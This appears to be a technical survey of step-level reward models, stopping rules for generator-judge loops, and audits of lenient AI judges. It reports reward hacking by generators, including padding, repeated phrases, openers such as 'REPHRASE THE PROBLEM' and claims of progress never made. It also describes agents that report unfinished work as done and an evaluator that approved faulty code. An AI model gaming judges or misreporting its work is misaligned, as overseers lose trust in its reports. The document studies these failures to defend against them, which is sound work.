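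| Training reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% |
| Outcome reward | 30.6% |
| Outcome reward and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Outcome reward and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Outcome reward and Delta | 30.7% |
| Outcome reward, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but the step scores then improved on the outcome reward alone by less than one point. For the strongest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters, they added 0.2 points.

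### Progress as another model sees it

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measured progress directly. They asked how much a step changes the chance that a second model, the prover, would finish the problem correctly. A step's credit is

Q + α(P after − P before)

where Q is the generator's own chance of success after the step, which comes from the outcome reward, and P is the prover's chance. The weight α was 3 or 5 in their training runs.

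The prover has to differ from the generator, because the change in the generator's own success rate only repeats the signal the outcome reward already provides. The prover also must not be too strong. Suppose a useful step raises the generator's chance of success from 10 to 30 percent. For a prover that keeps the best of four attempts, the chance rises from 34 to 76 percent, a clear gain. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97 to nearly 100 percent, so the step seems to achieve almost nothing. In the search experiments, four attempts worked best. A prover with 9 billion parameters also helped a 27-billion-parameter generator more than a prover with 27 billion did.

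To compute P, the prover must finish the problem many times from each step, so Setlur and colleagues trained a judge to predict P instead. Searching with this judge was over 8 percent more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome model. As a training reward, it raised accuracy by over 6 percent compared with the outcome reward alone and needed five to six times fewer samples.

The subtraction matters because a step that makes no progress can still have a high P. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level of P instead of its change, the generator learned to begin its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A prover that can solve the problem anyway still has a high chance of success after such a line, so the line received a high reward. One problem was to evaluate x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4. The generator rephrased the problem, said it would plug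 in the values, and answered −2 instead of the correct −12.

In theory the two versions should teach the same thing, because "P before" is the same for every possible next step. But training samples only a few of those steps, and without the subtraction it reinforces whichever ones it happened to sample.

### StepWiser's labels

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, used changes in the success rate to label training data for a judge. They had a model finish each problem 16 times from every step. The usual labelling rule calls a step good if at least one of those attempts succeeds, so a step that lowers the success rate from 60 to 55 percent gets the same label as one that raises it from 10 to 50. Their ratio rule calls a step good only if

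success rate after the step / success rate before it > threshold

The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about a step and give a verdict that matched the label. The table gives the judges' scores on ProcessBench, the error-finding test.

| Labels | Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | Judge with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt succeeds | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 36.2 | 60.5 |
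| Based on Setlur and colleagues' formula | 34.8 | 61.9 |

Progress labels clearly helped the larger judge and made little difference to the smaller one. They also helped in a search that regenerates each rejected step up to five times. Across two sets of problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 57.4 percent without a judge, 61.9 percent with a judge trained on the usual labels, and 63.3 percent with one trained on progress labels.

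However, these labels don't penalize stalling. With the threshold of 0.8 used in one experiment, a restatement that changes nothing counts as good because its ratio is 1. Ten steps in a row that each kept 81 percent of the success rate would also all count as good, although together they would cut it to about an eighth of its original value. The judge is also told to check only whether a step contains errors, so in effect Xiong and colleagues used progress to train a better error detector.

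The labels are also noisy. If the true success rate is 50 percent both before and after a restatement, the measured ratio will still be 0.8 or lower about 28 percent of the time by chance. A judge trained on many examples can average out some of this noise, but the labels take a lot of computing time to produce. Labelling the solutions for 40,000 problems with the 7-billion-parameter model took about two weeks on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

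### The chance that nothing has gone wrong

The conditional reward model of Zhang and colleagues asks how likely it is that a solution is still on track. The judge estimates h, the chance that a step ruins the solution, given that the earlier steps were sound. Multiplying the chances of survival gives

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

They take Φ to be log S, so the difference rule gives each step a reward of log(1 − h). This is never above zero, so padding can't raise the total. Suppose S drops from 1 to 0.9 at the first step, stays there through a restatement, then drops to 0.45. The three rewards are about −0.11, 0 and −0.69.

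S starts at 1 and can only fall, unlike an estimate that climbs from 0.2 to 0.9, so it measures how much of that starting value the run has kept. To discourage a generator from protecting its score by writing nothing, the judge was trained to give a low S to any complete solution with a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues used several judges to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking any answers. They measured repetition as the share of two- or three-word sequences in a response that had already appeared in it. With an ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell, responses grew very long, and repetition came close to its maximum of 1. One response worked on a question about the first nine terms of a sequence, then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" several times and trailed off into "Let" and "Let9". Training stayed stable with the conditional model. The table gives the average over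 six sets of problems.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9% |
| PURE's worst-step rule | 42.2% |
| Checked answers only | 43.7% |
| Conditional reward | 48.5% |
| Conditional reward and checked answers | 49.7% |

A judge with no access to the answers beat a reward based on the answers, but gaps of a few points in the average mean little because two of the six sets have only 30 problems each. On one of them, the conditional reward scored 43.3 percent alone and 33.3 percent with checked answers added.

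Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from the shaping theorem, but the theorem doesn't protect it from hacking. The version without checked answers has no outcome reward, and Φ doesn't return to zero at the end, so the rewards add up to log S, the judge's rating of the finished solution on a log scale. The method resists reward hacking only as far as this judge is hard to fool, and the evidence on that comes from training one 7-billion-parameter generator.

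### Step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* limits when the judge has any influence. If some of the generator's answers to a problem are right and others wrong, training uses only the answer checker. If all are wrong, the checker gives no signal, and step scores take over. Each step's credit c is the sum of the scores from that step to the end, and its advantage is

(c − average c) / standard deviation of c

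with the average and standard deviation taken over all steps of all the answers to that problem. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of problems for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's credit on every problem | 21.7% |
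| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from restricting the reward to failed groups, since even the crude product rule beats the answer checker under that restriction. The headline gains of about 20 percent for this model and 12 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of the relative gain on each test set, so solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50 percent improvement. In percentage points, the average gains are only 3.0 and 1.6.

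VeriGate does not reward progress, and its formula would still favour longer answers if the judge were lenient. Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 to every step of two wrong answers, one with two steps and one with ten. The credits c are 2 and 1 in the short answer and run from 10 down to 1 in the long one, with an overall average of 4.8. Both steps of the short answer therefore get negative advantages, while the first six steps of the long one get positive advantages. The paper proves that adding the same amount to every c changes nothing, but the proof doesn't cover this case, because raising every step score adds more to c where more steps remain.

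The restriction also excludes fewer problems than it seems to. Before training, all the answers were wrong on 45.6 percent of the MATH problems and 82.9 percent of a harder set, so the judge would supply most of the signal on hard problems.

### Step costs, length limits and conditional pay

Simpler remedies need no estimate of progress. The earlier example gave a reward of 0.1 for each approved step and 1 for finishing. A developer could instead subtract reward for each step, or reward steps only if the answer is right. The table compares these schemes with a difference reward in which Φ starts at 0.2 and returns to zero at the end.

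| Reward | Finishes at step 8 | Never finishes | Stalls, finishes at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per step, plus bonus | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Same, less 0.12 per step | 0.84 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Step pay only if the answer is right | 1.8 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Difference reward, plus bonus | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A conditional reward removes the incentive to never finish but leaves a large one to pad a correct solution. ScalePRM avoided padding by dividing a fixed total reward among the steps, but its generator learned to put everything into one step. A conditional reward also doesn't help with problems where every attempt fails, which are the ones VeriGate uses step scores for. The difference reward removes the incentive to stall, but with γ = 1 it doesn't favor finishing sooner. Only the step penalty makes finishing at step 8 the best of the three.

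But a step penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward for the judge's approval and small enough not to discourage thinking. Suppose steps earn nothing and each carries a penalty of 0.05. A generator can answer now and be right 30 percent of the time, or take eight more steps and be right 60 percent of the time. The extra steps raise the expected bonus by 0.3 but add 0.4 in penalties, so the generator gets a higher expected reward by guessing now.

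Penalties can also fail to stop padding. Gao and colleagues tried deducting a penalty at each step and, separately, dividing the rewards by the number of steps. With either method, repeating the last sentence of a correct solution often enough could still raise its total reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cruder method, truncation, which withholds the reward from answers above a length limit. This does not prevent padding below the limit.

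Experiments give some indirect support to the worry about premature answers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the logarithm of ordinary step scores as the reward, which makes every step a small penalty. Responses quickly became short, and phrases such as "let's check" disappeared. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for the conditional reward. However, responses shrank in the same way under a variant that gave each step a positive reward, 1 − h, and a per-step penalty can't explain that. The conditional reward also penalizes risky steps, but it did not cause a collapse.

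### Claimed progress and useful backtracking

A generator can raise Φ by claiming progress it hasn't made. If the judge accepts the sentence "this proves the key lemma", Φ might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, giving a reward of 0.4. The difference rule limits the damage, because false claims made from a starting Φ of 0.5 can earn at most 0.5 in total. But training can reinforce even a small gain if it is reliable. Setting Φ to zero at the end cancels the gain, at least when training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it.

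Having a model finish the problem is a more reliable way to estimate Φ, because an empty claim doesn't help the model find the answer. But this only works on problems with known answers, and an empty claim can still raise the score from a judge trained to predict the result. Setlur and colleagues kept their judge fixed during training, and the generator surpassed the provers within a few updates. Accuracy still improved, which is encouraging, but their generators had at most 9 billion parameters.

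Backtracking raises the opposite problem. Suppose a generator follows a method that can't work, but the judge misses the flaw and sets Φ at 0.5. When the generator detects the flaw and starts again, the judge lowers Φ to 0.3. The true chance of success has gone up, but the reward for that step is −0.2. If the new method then brings Φ to 0.8, the total gain from 0.5 is 0.3, the same as without the detour. Training that credits a step with all the later changes in Φ can therefore make up for the loss. But if training credits only the immediate change, as in the prover's part of Setlur and colleagues' formula, it penalizes the generator for admitting a mistake.

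Zhang and colleagues found that phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" became more common during training with the conditional reward, and accuracy also rose. This happened even though the conditional reward seems worse suited to backtracking, because S can't recover once it has fallen. They counted only the phrases, so the generator may have been correcting itself more often or only writing as if it were.

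## When should a loop stop?

Rewarding progress changes what a generator learns in training, but a loop that is being used also needs a rule for ending each run. The simplest rules ignore the judge's verdict, so a judge that approves everything can't affect them, but they guarantee very little about the result.

### Three simple limits

A step limit ends the run after a fixed number of rounds. The run is certain to end if each round finishes and the program itself counts the rounds. A spending limit caps the tokens or money used, which is useful because some rounds use far more than others. If the program checks the total only between rounds, the run can exceed the limit by as much as one round uses.

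A stagnation limit ends the run after *k* rounds in a row without a change. An agent that keeps making new but useless changes never triggers this limit, so the run also needs one of the other limits.

Any of these limits can end a run before the work is done, so the loop should record why it stopped. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, lists five end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An error or a spent budget never counts as success. Macedo also classified 50 loops from a public collection of designs for coding agents and found that 74 percent named their end states. About 70 percent relied mainly on automatic checks, such as a program's exit code or a format rule, and 22 percent on a model as judge. Macedo did not run the loops, so these figures describe only their designs.

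### Stopping when the text stops changing

A stagnation limit has to define "no change". *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) measures change by comparing the meanings of successive drafts. One model writes an answer, a second criticizes it, and the first revises it. A separate small model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two drafts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds.

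Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but the proof depends entirely on the six-round cap. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that the drafts must converge on a single final text, but withdrew the claim because nothing guarantees that a language model's revisions get steadily closer together. In the experiment, the distances between revisions shrank on average, but they shrank at every round in only about 5 percent of runs.

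The table gives results for 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. A model scored quality from 0 to 1, and the six-round loop averaged 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic approves | 6.0 | no change | no change |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also stop when judged quality stops rising | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
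| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Ending the loop once the drafts had largely stopped changing saved tokens with no measurable loss of quality. Scoring every draft used more tokens than the skipped rounds saved. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the critic almost never approved a draft. Keeping the first draft scored highest of the practical rules, so revision was not worthwhile on these short questions.

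The last row suggests that the loop often produced a better draft than the one any rule selected. Part of that gap must be noise, however, because the best round was picked and graded using the same noisy scores.

In one example, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. Over four rounds, the answer grew from 16 words to 162, while the distance in meaning between drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.007. A rule based on meaning can therefore detect padding as stagnation, which a search for repeated text would miss, but it doesn't show whether the drafts have settled on the right answer.

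### When another repair does harm

Revision can also ruin good work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe each round of repair with two probabilities. A repair turns bad work into good work with probability α, and it damages good work with probability β. Let *b* be the current belief that the work is good. After one more repair, that belief becomes

b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α

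Subtracting *b* gives the expected gain from the repair:

gain = (1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the chance of fixing bad work and the second is the chance of breaking good work. The gain is positive only if

b < α/(α + β)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. At a belief of 0.5, the gain is 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10, so another repair is worthwhile. At a belief of 0.9, the gain is 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.06, so the loop should stop. If the loop repairs every time, the chance of good work moves towards 0.75 from either side. It rises from 0.5 to 0.60 and then 0.66, or falls from 0.9 to 0.84 and then about 0.80.

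The threshold depends only on the repairs. The judge matters because its verdicts change *b*, according to Bayes' rule. After an approval, the new belief is

(b × share of good work accepted) / (b × share of good work accepted + (1 − b) × share of bad work accepted)

The careful judge from the first section accepts 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work. If the probability that the work is good starts at 0.5, an approval raises it to 0.82, which is above the threshold, so the loop stops. A rejection lowers it to 0.11, so the loop repairs the work.

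With an approve-all judge, the two shares are equal and cancel, so *b* does not change. Its rare rejections do not change *b* either.

The loop can then use only its starting belief and the repair rates. From 0.5, the belief climbs towards 0.75 without reaching it, so the loop keeps repairing until it hits its step limit. Wu and colleagues allow for this by letting a developer require a minimum gain. If each repair must raise the belief by at least 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.725 and the loop stops after five repairs, but it makes all five whether the work is good or bad.

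### Rising approval, falling quality

The share of work that a judge approves is

share approved = false acceptance rate + J × share of good work

If the judge's error rates stay fixed and J is positive, approval falls when quality falls. But the error rates can change during a run, for example because later mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose 70 percent of the work is good at first, and the careful judge approves 69 percent of all work. Later only 40 percent is good, and the judge still accepts 90 percent of the good work but now accepts 80 percent of the bad work. Approval has risen to 84 percent, although the share of good work has fallen by 30 points.

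Wu and colleagues show the same thing happening to a single solution. A model correctly calculated a charge of 75 dollars, based on one payment every 10 minutes, but the judge approved it in only four of eight votes. The repairing model had received a corrupted copy of the problem, with one payment every 17 minutes. It changed the answer to 40 dollars, and the judge approved the new answer in six of eight votes.

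In these stress tests, the repairing model was deliberately given altered numbers or conditions, while the judge saw the original problem. On 500 grade-school problems from GSM8K, the first repair had an α of 0.32 and a β of 0.79, so the threshold was only 0.29. Repairing every solution five times cut the share of correct answers from 70.0 to 11.6 percent. VRR-Stop, the rule that Wu and colleagues derived from the gain formula, reached 72.2 percent with an average of 0.72 repairs.

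VRR-Stop beat five fixed repairs by 60.6 points, mostly by avoiding harmful repairs. It beat making no repairs by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. A simpler rule, stopping when most votes were to approve, reached 69.0 percent.

The model underestimates the damage from repeated repairs. With constant α and β, it predicts that about 29 percent of the solutions would end up correct, but only 11.6 percent did, which means that later repairs did worse than the first. A good judge doesn't prevent such damage if the loop keeps making repairs regardless of the judge's verdicts. In a related test with a judge whose J was about 0.8, five fixed repairs still cut accuracy from 72.7 to 9.7 percent.

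### A fallback for judges with a J near zero

VRR-Stop has to estimate the judge's error rates. It collects several votes on each solution and looks for two groups of solutions, one that tends to get many approvals and one that tends to get few. When J is close to zero, the groups overlap almost completely and the estimate can be badly wrong.

This happened with a Llama model that had a J of 0.03. It rejected 61 percent of good solutions and 64 percent of bad ones, but VRR-Stop estimated that it rejected only 8 percent of the good ones. Under the update rule, its many rejections therefore counted as strong evidence of bad work, so the loop tried to repair correct solutions and broke them.

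For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback, VRR-Guard, which needs no estimate of the error rates. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, with uncorrupted repairs in the first row.

| Test | J | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
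| Helpful repairs, Qwen 3B | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Harmful repairs, Qwen 3B | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Harmful repairs, Llama 8B | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

With an approve-all judge, the fallback would nearly always return the first version. If that version gets all eight votes, no later one can get five more. The fallback protects good first drafts, but the loop may still use its whole budget on versions it then discards. The developer also has to know when to use the fallback. Wu and colleagues check this by comparing the judge's acceptance rates on labelled good and bad work.

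### Limiting the share of wrong acceptances

Wu and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates stay stable for a while. This assumption is doubtful when the generator sees the judge's scores and adapts to them, because wrong acceptances can then accumulate over a run. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses labelled past runs to limit these errors without assuming anything about how the generator adapts.

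The method measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a number that works like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the proposal is right, with odds set so that the payout averages at most one dollar if the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal has at most a 5 percent chance of a payout of 20 dollars or more, so a large payout is good evidence that the proposal is right.

Suppose the past runs include 99 wrong proposals from the same round. The method mixes the judge's score for the new proposal with the scores of those 99 and divides one dollar among all 100, putting more money on scores typical of correct proposals. The payout is 100 times the stake on the new proposal. If that proposal is wrong, it is interchangeable with the other 99, so its stake averages one cent and its payout averages one dollar. If its score is typical of correct work, its stake might be 40 cents, which gives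 a payout of $40 and an e-value of 40.

If a judge gives every proposal the same score, the e-value is always 1, so the basic form of the method accepts nothing. The loop runs to its step limit and returns no result rather than a false success.

More rounds mean more chances of a high e-value by luck, so the method divides the permitted error among the rounds. With an error target of 10 percent and 50 equally weighted rounds, accepting one proposal on its own requires an e-value of 1/(0.10 × 1/50) = 500, but a comparison with 99 wrong proposals can give at most 100.

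To make the method less strict, Hegazy and colleagues replay the loop with lower requirements on a second set of labelled runs. They choose the lowest requirement that keeps the average error within the target, allowing for any possible result on the new run. The choice is complicated because a lower requirement can sometimes prevent an error by ending the loop at an early correct proposal, before a wrong one comes along.

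The guarantee covers the share of accepted proposals that are wrong, averaged over runs. This average stays at or below the target no matter when the loop stops, as long as it doesn't continue past the number of acceptances the user asked for. A run that accepts nothing counts as having no errors. So a loop that accepts one proposal in 20 percent of its runs and none in the rest would meet a 10 percent target even if half of its acceptances were wrong.

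The main assumption is that the new run is interchangeable with the labelled ones, which in practice means that they all use the same generator, judge and mix of tasks. After a model update, the developer would need new labelled runs.

Hegazy and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where the judge became less reliable over 50 rounds. The judge at first scored the correct target higher, then gradually shifted to scoring a neighboring one higher, and the generator followed the scores. The average error was 8.2 percent, against a target of 10 percent.

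The researchers then applied the method to protein design, where the task was to build a protein around a fixed fragment that performs a function. In each of 30 rounds, a generator proposed eight structures, half of them developed from the previous round's winner. A judge that needs little compute predicted how proteins matching these structures would fold and scored the results. The labels came from AlphaFold 3, a prediction model that needs more compute. Each of two generators had 300 labelled runs, and the researchers tested the method on each run in turn, calibrating it on the other 299.

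They tried targets from 5 to 20 percent and asked for 1, 5 or 10 accepted designs. The error rose with the target but barely depended on the number of designs requested. Looser targets and larger requests returned more designs.

This is a realistic test of an adaptive generator, but all 300 runs came from only ten design tasks, so the calibration runs closely resembled the test runs. AlphaFold 3 is also an imperfect judge, so the guarantee only limits disagreement with AlphaFold 3. Laboratory tests might give a different error rate.

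### Separating the work from the decision to end it

Labelled runs are often unavailable, and many loops let the working agent decide when it has finished. VentureBeat illustrates the risk with a code migration that appeared to have succeeded, although the agent had left several pieces uncompiled and nobody noticed for days.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a goal command for long coding tasks, but they use different models to decide when to stop. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, the company's coding agent, Codex, stops when it is confident that it has met the stopping condition. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the separate small judge described earlier decides. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is "the worst judge of whether it's done". He expects the separate judge to work best on tasks with a checkable end, such as migrations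 and broken tests.

Because Claude Code's judge sees only the conversation, Anthropic advises users to name a measurable end state, say how the agent should prove it, and list anything that must not change. "All tests in this folder pass" is a suitable goal because the agent runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation. For a firmer check, users can have Claude Code run their own script after every turn.

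Claude Code also postpones the verdict if a command is still running in the background at the end of a turn. After 30 minutes, it prompts the agent to check whether the command is stuck. If the safeguard against turns without tool use stops the loop, the goal stays open instead of counting as met.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the agent present evidence before it can give a verdict. The harness, the program that runs the agent and its tools, keeps a file of claims and evidence. The agent chooses what to investigate and proposes entries, but the harness admits or rejects them and grades their evidence. A claim with no source gets a low grade, a claim that points to a real line of code gets a higher one, and only a result the harness has reproduced itself gets the highest.

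In one task, the agent had to predict whether a change to a program would pass its tests, without running them. To accept the change, it had to analyze a sample of the tests, cite the relevant code, confirm that each test existed and account for the tests it had skipped. The harness blocked the acceptance if any of this was missing or if the agent had marked a test as failing.

The test set had 64 good changes and 64 bad ones. Without these rules, the model GLM-5 rejected only about 10 of the bad changes. With them, it rejected about 28, but it also wrongly rejected more good ones. Its accuracy rose from 54.7 to 63.0 percent, and its J rose from about 0.09 to about 0.26. The accuracy of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, rose only from 69.5 to 70.8 percent. On a harder set of changes, GLM-5 stayed close to chance at 50.7 percent.

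A likely reason for these modest results is that the harness checks only that a cited line exists, not that it supports the claim. Evidence is much stronger when the harness reproduces it. In another task, the agent had to write a small program that triggered a suspected crash, and the harness ran it. The harness confirmed the crash in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the 142 corrected versions, although the agent submitted attempts for 138 of the corrected ones.

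These rules don't ensure that a run finishes. The evidence can improve only a limited number of times, because the file has a fixed number of sections and their grades never fall. But an agent can stop improving the evidence before there is enough for a verdict. He and colleagues therefore also set a budget, and a run that uses it up returns "no verdict".

### The cost of stopping too soon

Work on some tasks gets worse before it gets better. For example, rewriting the core of a program may break its tests for several rounds before the new version works. Suppose the chance that the program is good goes from 0.6 to 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.9. A rule based only on the expected change in the next round would stop at 0.6, because that change is a loss of 0.3.

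Wu and colleagues use such a rule, and their model can't represent a task in which the work gets worse before it gets better. That would require the rates α and β to change along the way, and the model keeps them constant. If one more repair then lowers the chance of good work, no fixed number of further repairs can raise that chance above its current level.

The one-step rule can stop too soon even when the rates are constant, because it doesn't account for what the judge's later verdicts may show. In the earlier example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a belief of 0.8 is above the threshold, so the rule stops with an 80 percent chance that the work is good. If the loop instead repairs the work once, shows it to the careful judge, and repairs it again only if the judge rejects it, the chance is 82.5 percent.

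In the test with helpful repairs, VRR-Stop scored three points lower than five fixed repairs, and the fallback scored 6.5 points lower. VRR-Stop did worse in a test where the repairs changed partway through. Wu and colleagues cut the first solutions short, so only 45 percent were correct. Two repairs raised this to 87 percent, but then they began corrupting the repairs, and accuracy fell to 12 percent by the sixth round. VRR-Stop reached only 69.3 percent because it relied on rates measured in the first round. Even with the true first-round rates, it would have reached only 72.0 percent.

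The loop can instead stop only after several rounds without improvement. In the rewriting example, a loop that allows two such rounds stops just before the improvement, so it needs to allow three. If the loop keeps the earlier version, a failed rewrite wastes only the extra rounds. Suppose saving one round is worth a 0.02 chance of success. Three rounds are then worth 0.06, and a successful rewrite adds 0.3, so waiting is worthwhile if more than one rewrite in five succeeds. This assumes the judge can identify the better version. An approve-all judge can't, so the loop could run long enough for the rewrite to work and still return the wrong version.

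## How can a judge be tested and trained to reject?

A high approval rate can mean that the work is good or that the judge is lax. A developer can find out which by testing the judge on work whose quality is already known.

### Planting bad work

An audit mixes items of known quality into the judge's usual workload and records how many of each kind it accepts. The items should reach the judge with the same prompt and history as ordinary work. A useful set contains:

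- work with a known fault, such as a correct solution with one altered step
- empty work, such as a blank response or a lone opening sentence
- repetitive work, such as a solution that states the same step five times
- valid but useless work, such as a code change that has no effect
- good work, because without it a judge that rejects everything would look perfect

The repetitive and useless items suit a judge that decides whether a loop is making progress. A judge of final answers may be right to accept a correct answer with some repetition, so the developer has to decide beforehand what the judge should reject.

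A single acceptance rate for all the bad items can be misleading. Suppose a judge accepts every restatement and 5 percent of false statements. If the audit contains 45 false statements and five restatements, the judge accepts about 14 percent of the bad items. With 25 of each, the same judge accepts about 52 percent. The audit should therefore report separate rates for each kind of bad item and for good work.

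Developers should also repeat the audit whenever the generator changes, whether through training, a new prompt or a new model. Few developers would have thought to include the phrase "Thought Process:" in an audit before a generator began to win approval with it. Reading some of the changed generator's approved outputs is a good way to find items for the next audit.

### Telling 5 percent from 20 percent

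Suppose a developer can tolerate a judge that accepts 5 percent of bad work, but not one that accepts 20 percent. A simple rule is to pass the judge if it accepts at most 10 percent of the planted bad items. The binomial distribution gives the chance that this rule fails a tolerable judge or passes an intolerable one.

| Planted bad items | Most it may accept | Chance that the 5% judge fails | Chance that the 20% judge passes |
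|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

An audit needs 50 items for each kind of bad work to bring both chances below 5 percent, so an audit with four kinds needs about 200 bad items. The items also have to differ from each other, since 50 copies of one flaw mostly test whether the judge notices that flaw.

A judge that rejects all 50 bad items in the test may still accept bad work elsewhere. A judge that accepts 6 percent of bad work has almost a 5 percent chance of rejecting all 50.

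The results of an audit also make the approval rate more informative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the earlier formula for the share of work that a judge approves, a standard correction in medical testing:

share of good work = (share approved − false acceptance rate) / J

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90 percent of good work and 30 percent of bad work, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. If the judge approves 66 percent of all the work, about 60 percent of the work is good. If it approves 30 percent, the best estimate is that none of the work is good, because false acceptances alone would produce that rate. They calculate that in that case a developer needs about 200 labelled items, half of them good, to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

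*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two error rates to test whether a system meets a required standard. Suppose the standard allows at most 10 percent of the work to be bad, and the judge is the careful one from the first section, which rejects 80 percent of bad work and 10 percent of good work. If exactly 10 percent of the work were bad, the judge would reject 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17 percent of everything, so the developer should compare the judge's rejection rate with 17 percent instead of 10.

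These corrections remain valid if the share of good work changes, but not if the judge's error rates change. They also fail for a judge that approves everything, because the formula would then divide by zero.

### Anthropic's evaluator for long coding runs

In March 2026, Anthropic published Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of building a judge for coding runs that last several hours. One agent expanded a short request into a specification, another wrote the program, and the judge tested it. All three used Claude.

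In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its instructions to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Using a separate evaluator didn't remove the leniency, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make it skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

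The evaluator tested the running program itself instead of relying on the generator's account. It used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the program as a user would, and it also checked the program's database. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on a list of what the finished stage had to do. For one stage of a program for making video games, the list had 27 items. The evaluator also graded each stage on broader criteria such as functionality and code quality, and it sent the work back if any score was below the threshold.

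It found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. In a later music program, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

*Harness design for long-running application development* reports that a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to build the game program, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system took six hours and $200, and its game was playable. The full system cost more than 20 times as much, but it also planned and built many more features, so the evaluator accounts for only part of the difference.

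The cost breakdown is clearer for the music program, which was built with a newer model and a simpler setup. The total was $124.70. Three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39, or about 8 percent of that, and the two rounds of building that followed a rejection cost another $42.77. Most of the expense of a strict judge therefore came from the extra building after rejections.

Rajasekaran gives no acceptance rates for planted good and bad work, so we can't calculate J for the tuned evaluator. The evaluator still missed some bugs, especially in features several menus deep. Rajasekaran also found that the newer model did some tasks reliably by itself, and for those the evaluator added unnecessary overhead.

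### Self-trained verification

Tuning a prompt by hand depends on a person noticing each mistake. Training can use many more examples, although *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that judges remain inaccurate even after fine-tuning to match human labels.

Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verification uses the fact that a judge does better when it can see a correct solution. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, an attempted solution and a correct reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a criticism and a verdict, and training moves the probability it gives each word towards the teacher's. Training also rewards verdicts that match the known answer. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

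One test problem defines a sequence whose first 2,020 terms are 1 to 2,020, and in which every later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The generator took the limit to be the plain average of the starting terms and answered 1,010. An untrained judge accepted this answer. The trained judge rejected it because the repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The correct limit is 1,347.

Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, served as both generator and judge in the main experiments. The judge criticized each attempt and the generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that the generator alone solved less than a fifth of the time, the loop's success rate was 20.6 percent with an untrained judge and 27.4 percent with the trained one. The gains were larger on science questions.

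| System | Hardest science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained judge | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained judge | 21.0% | 42.4% |
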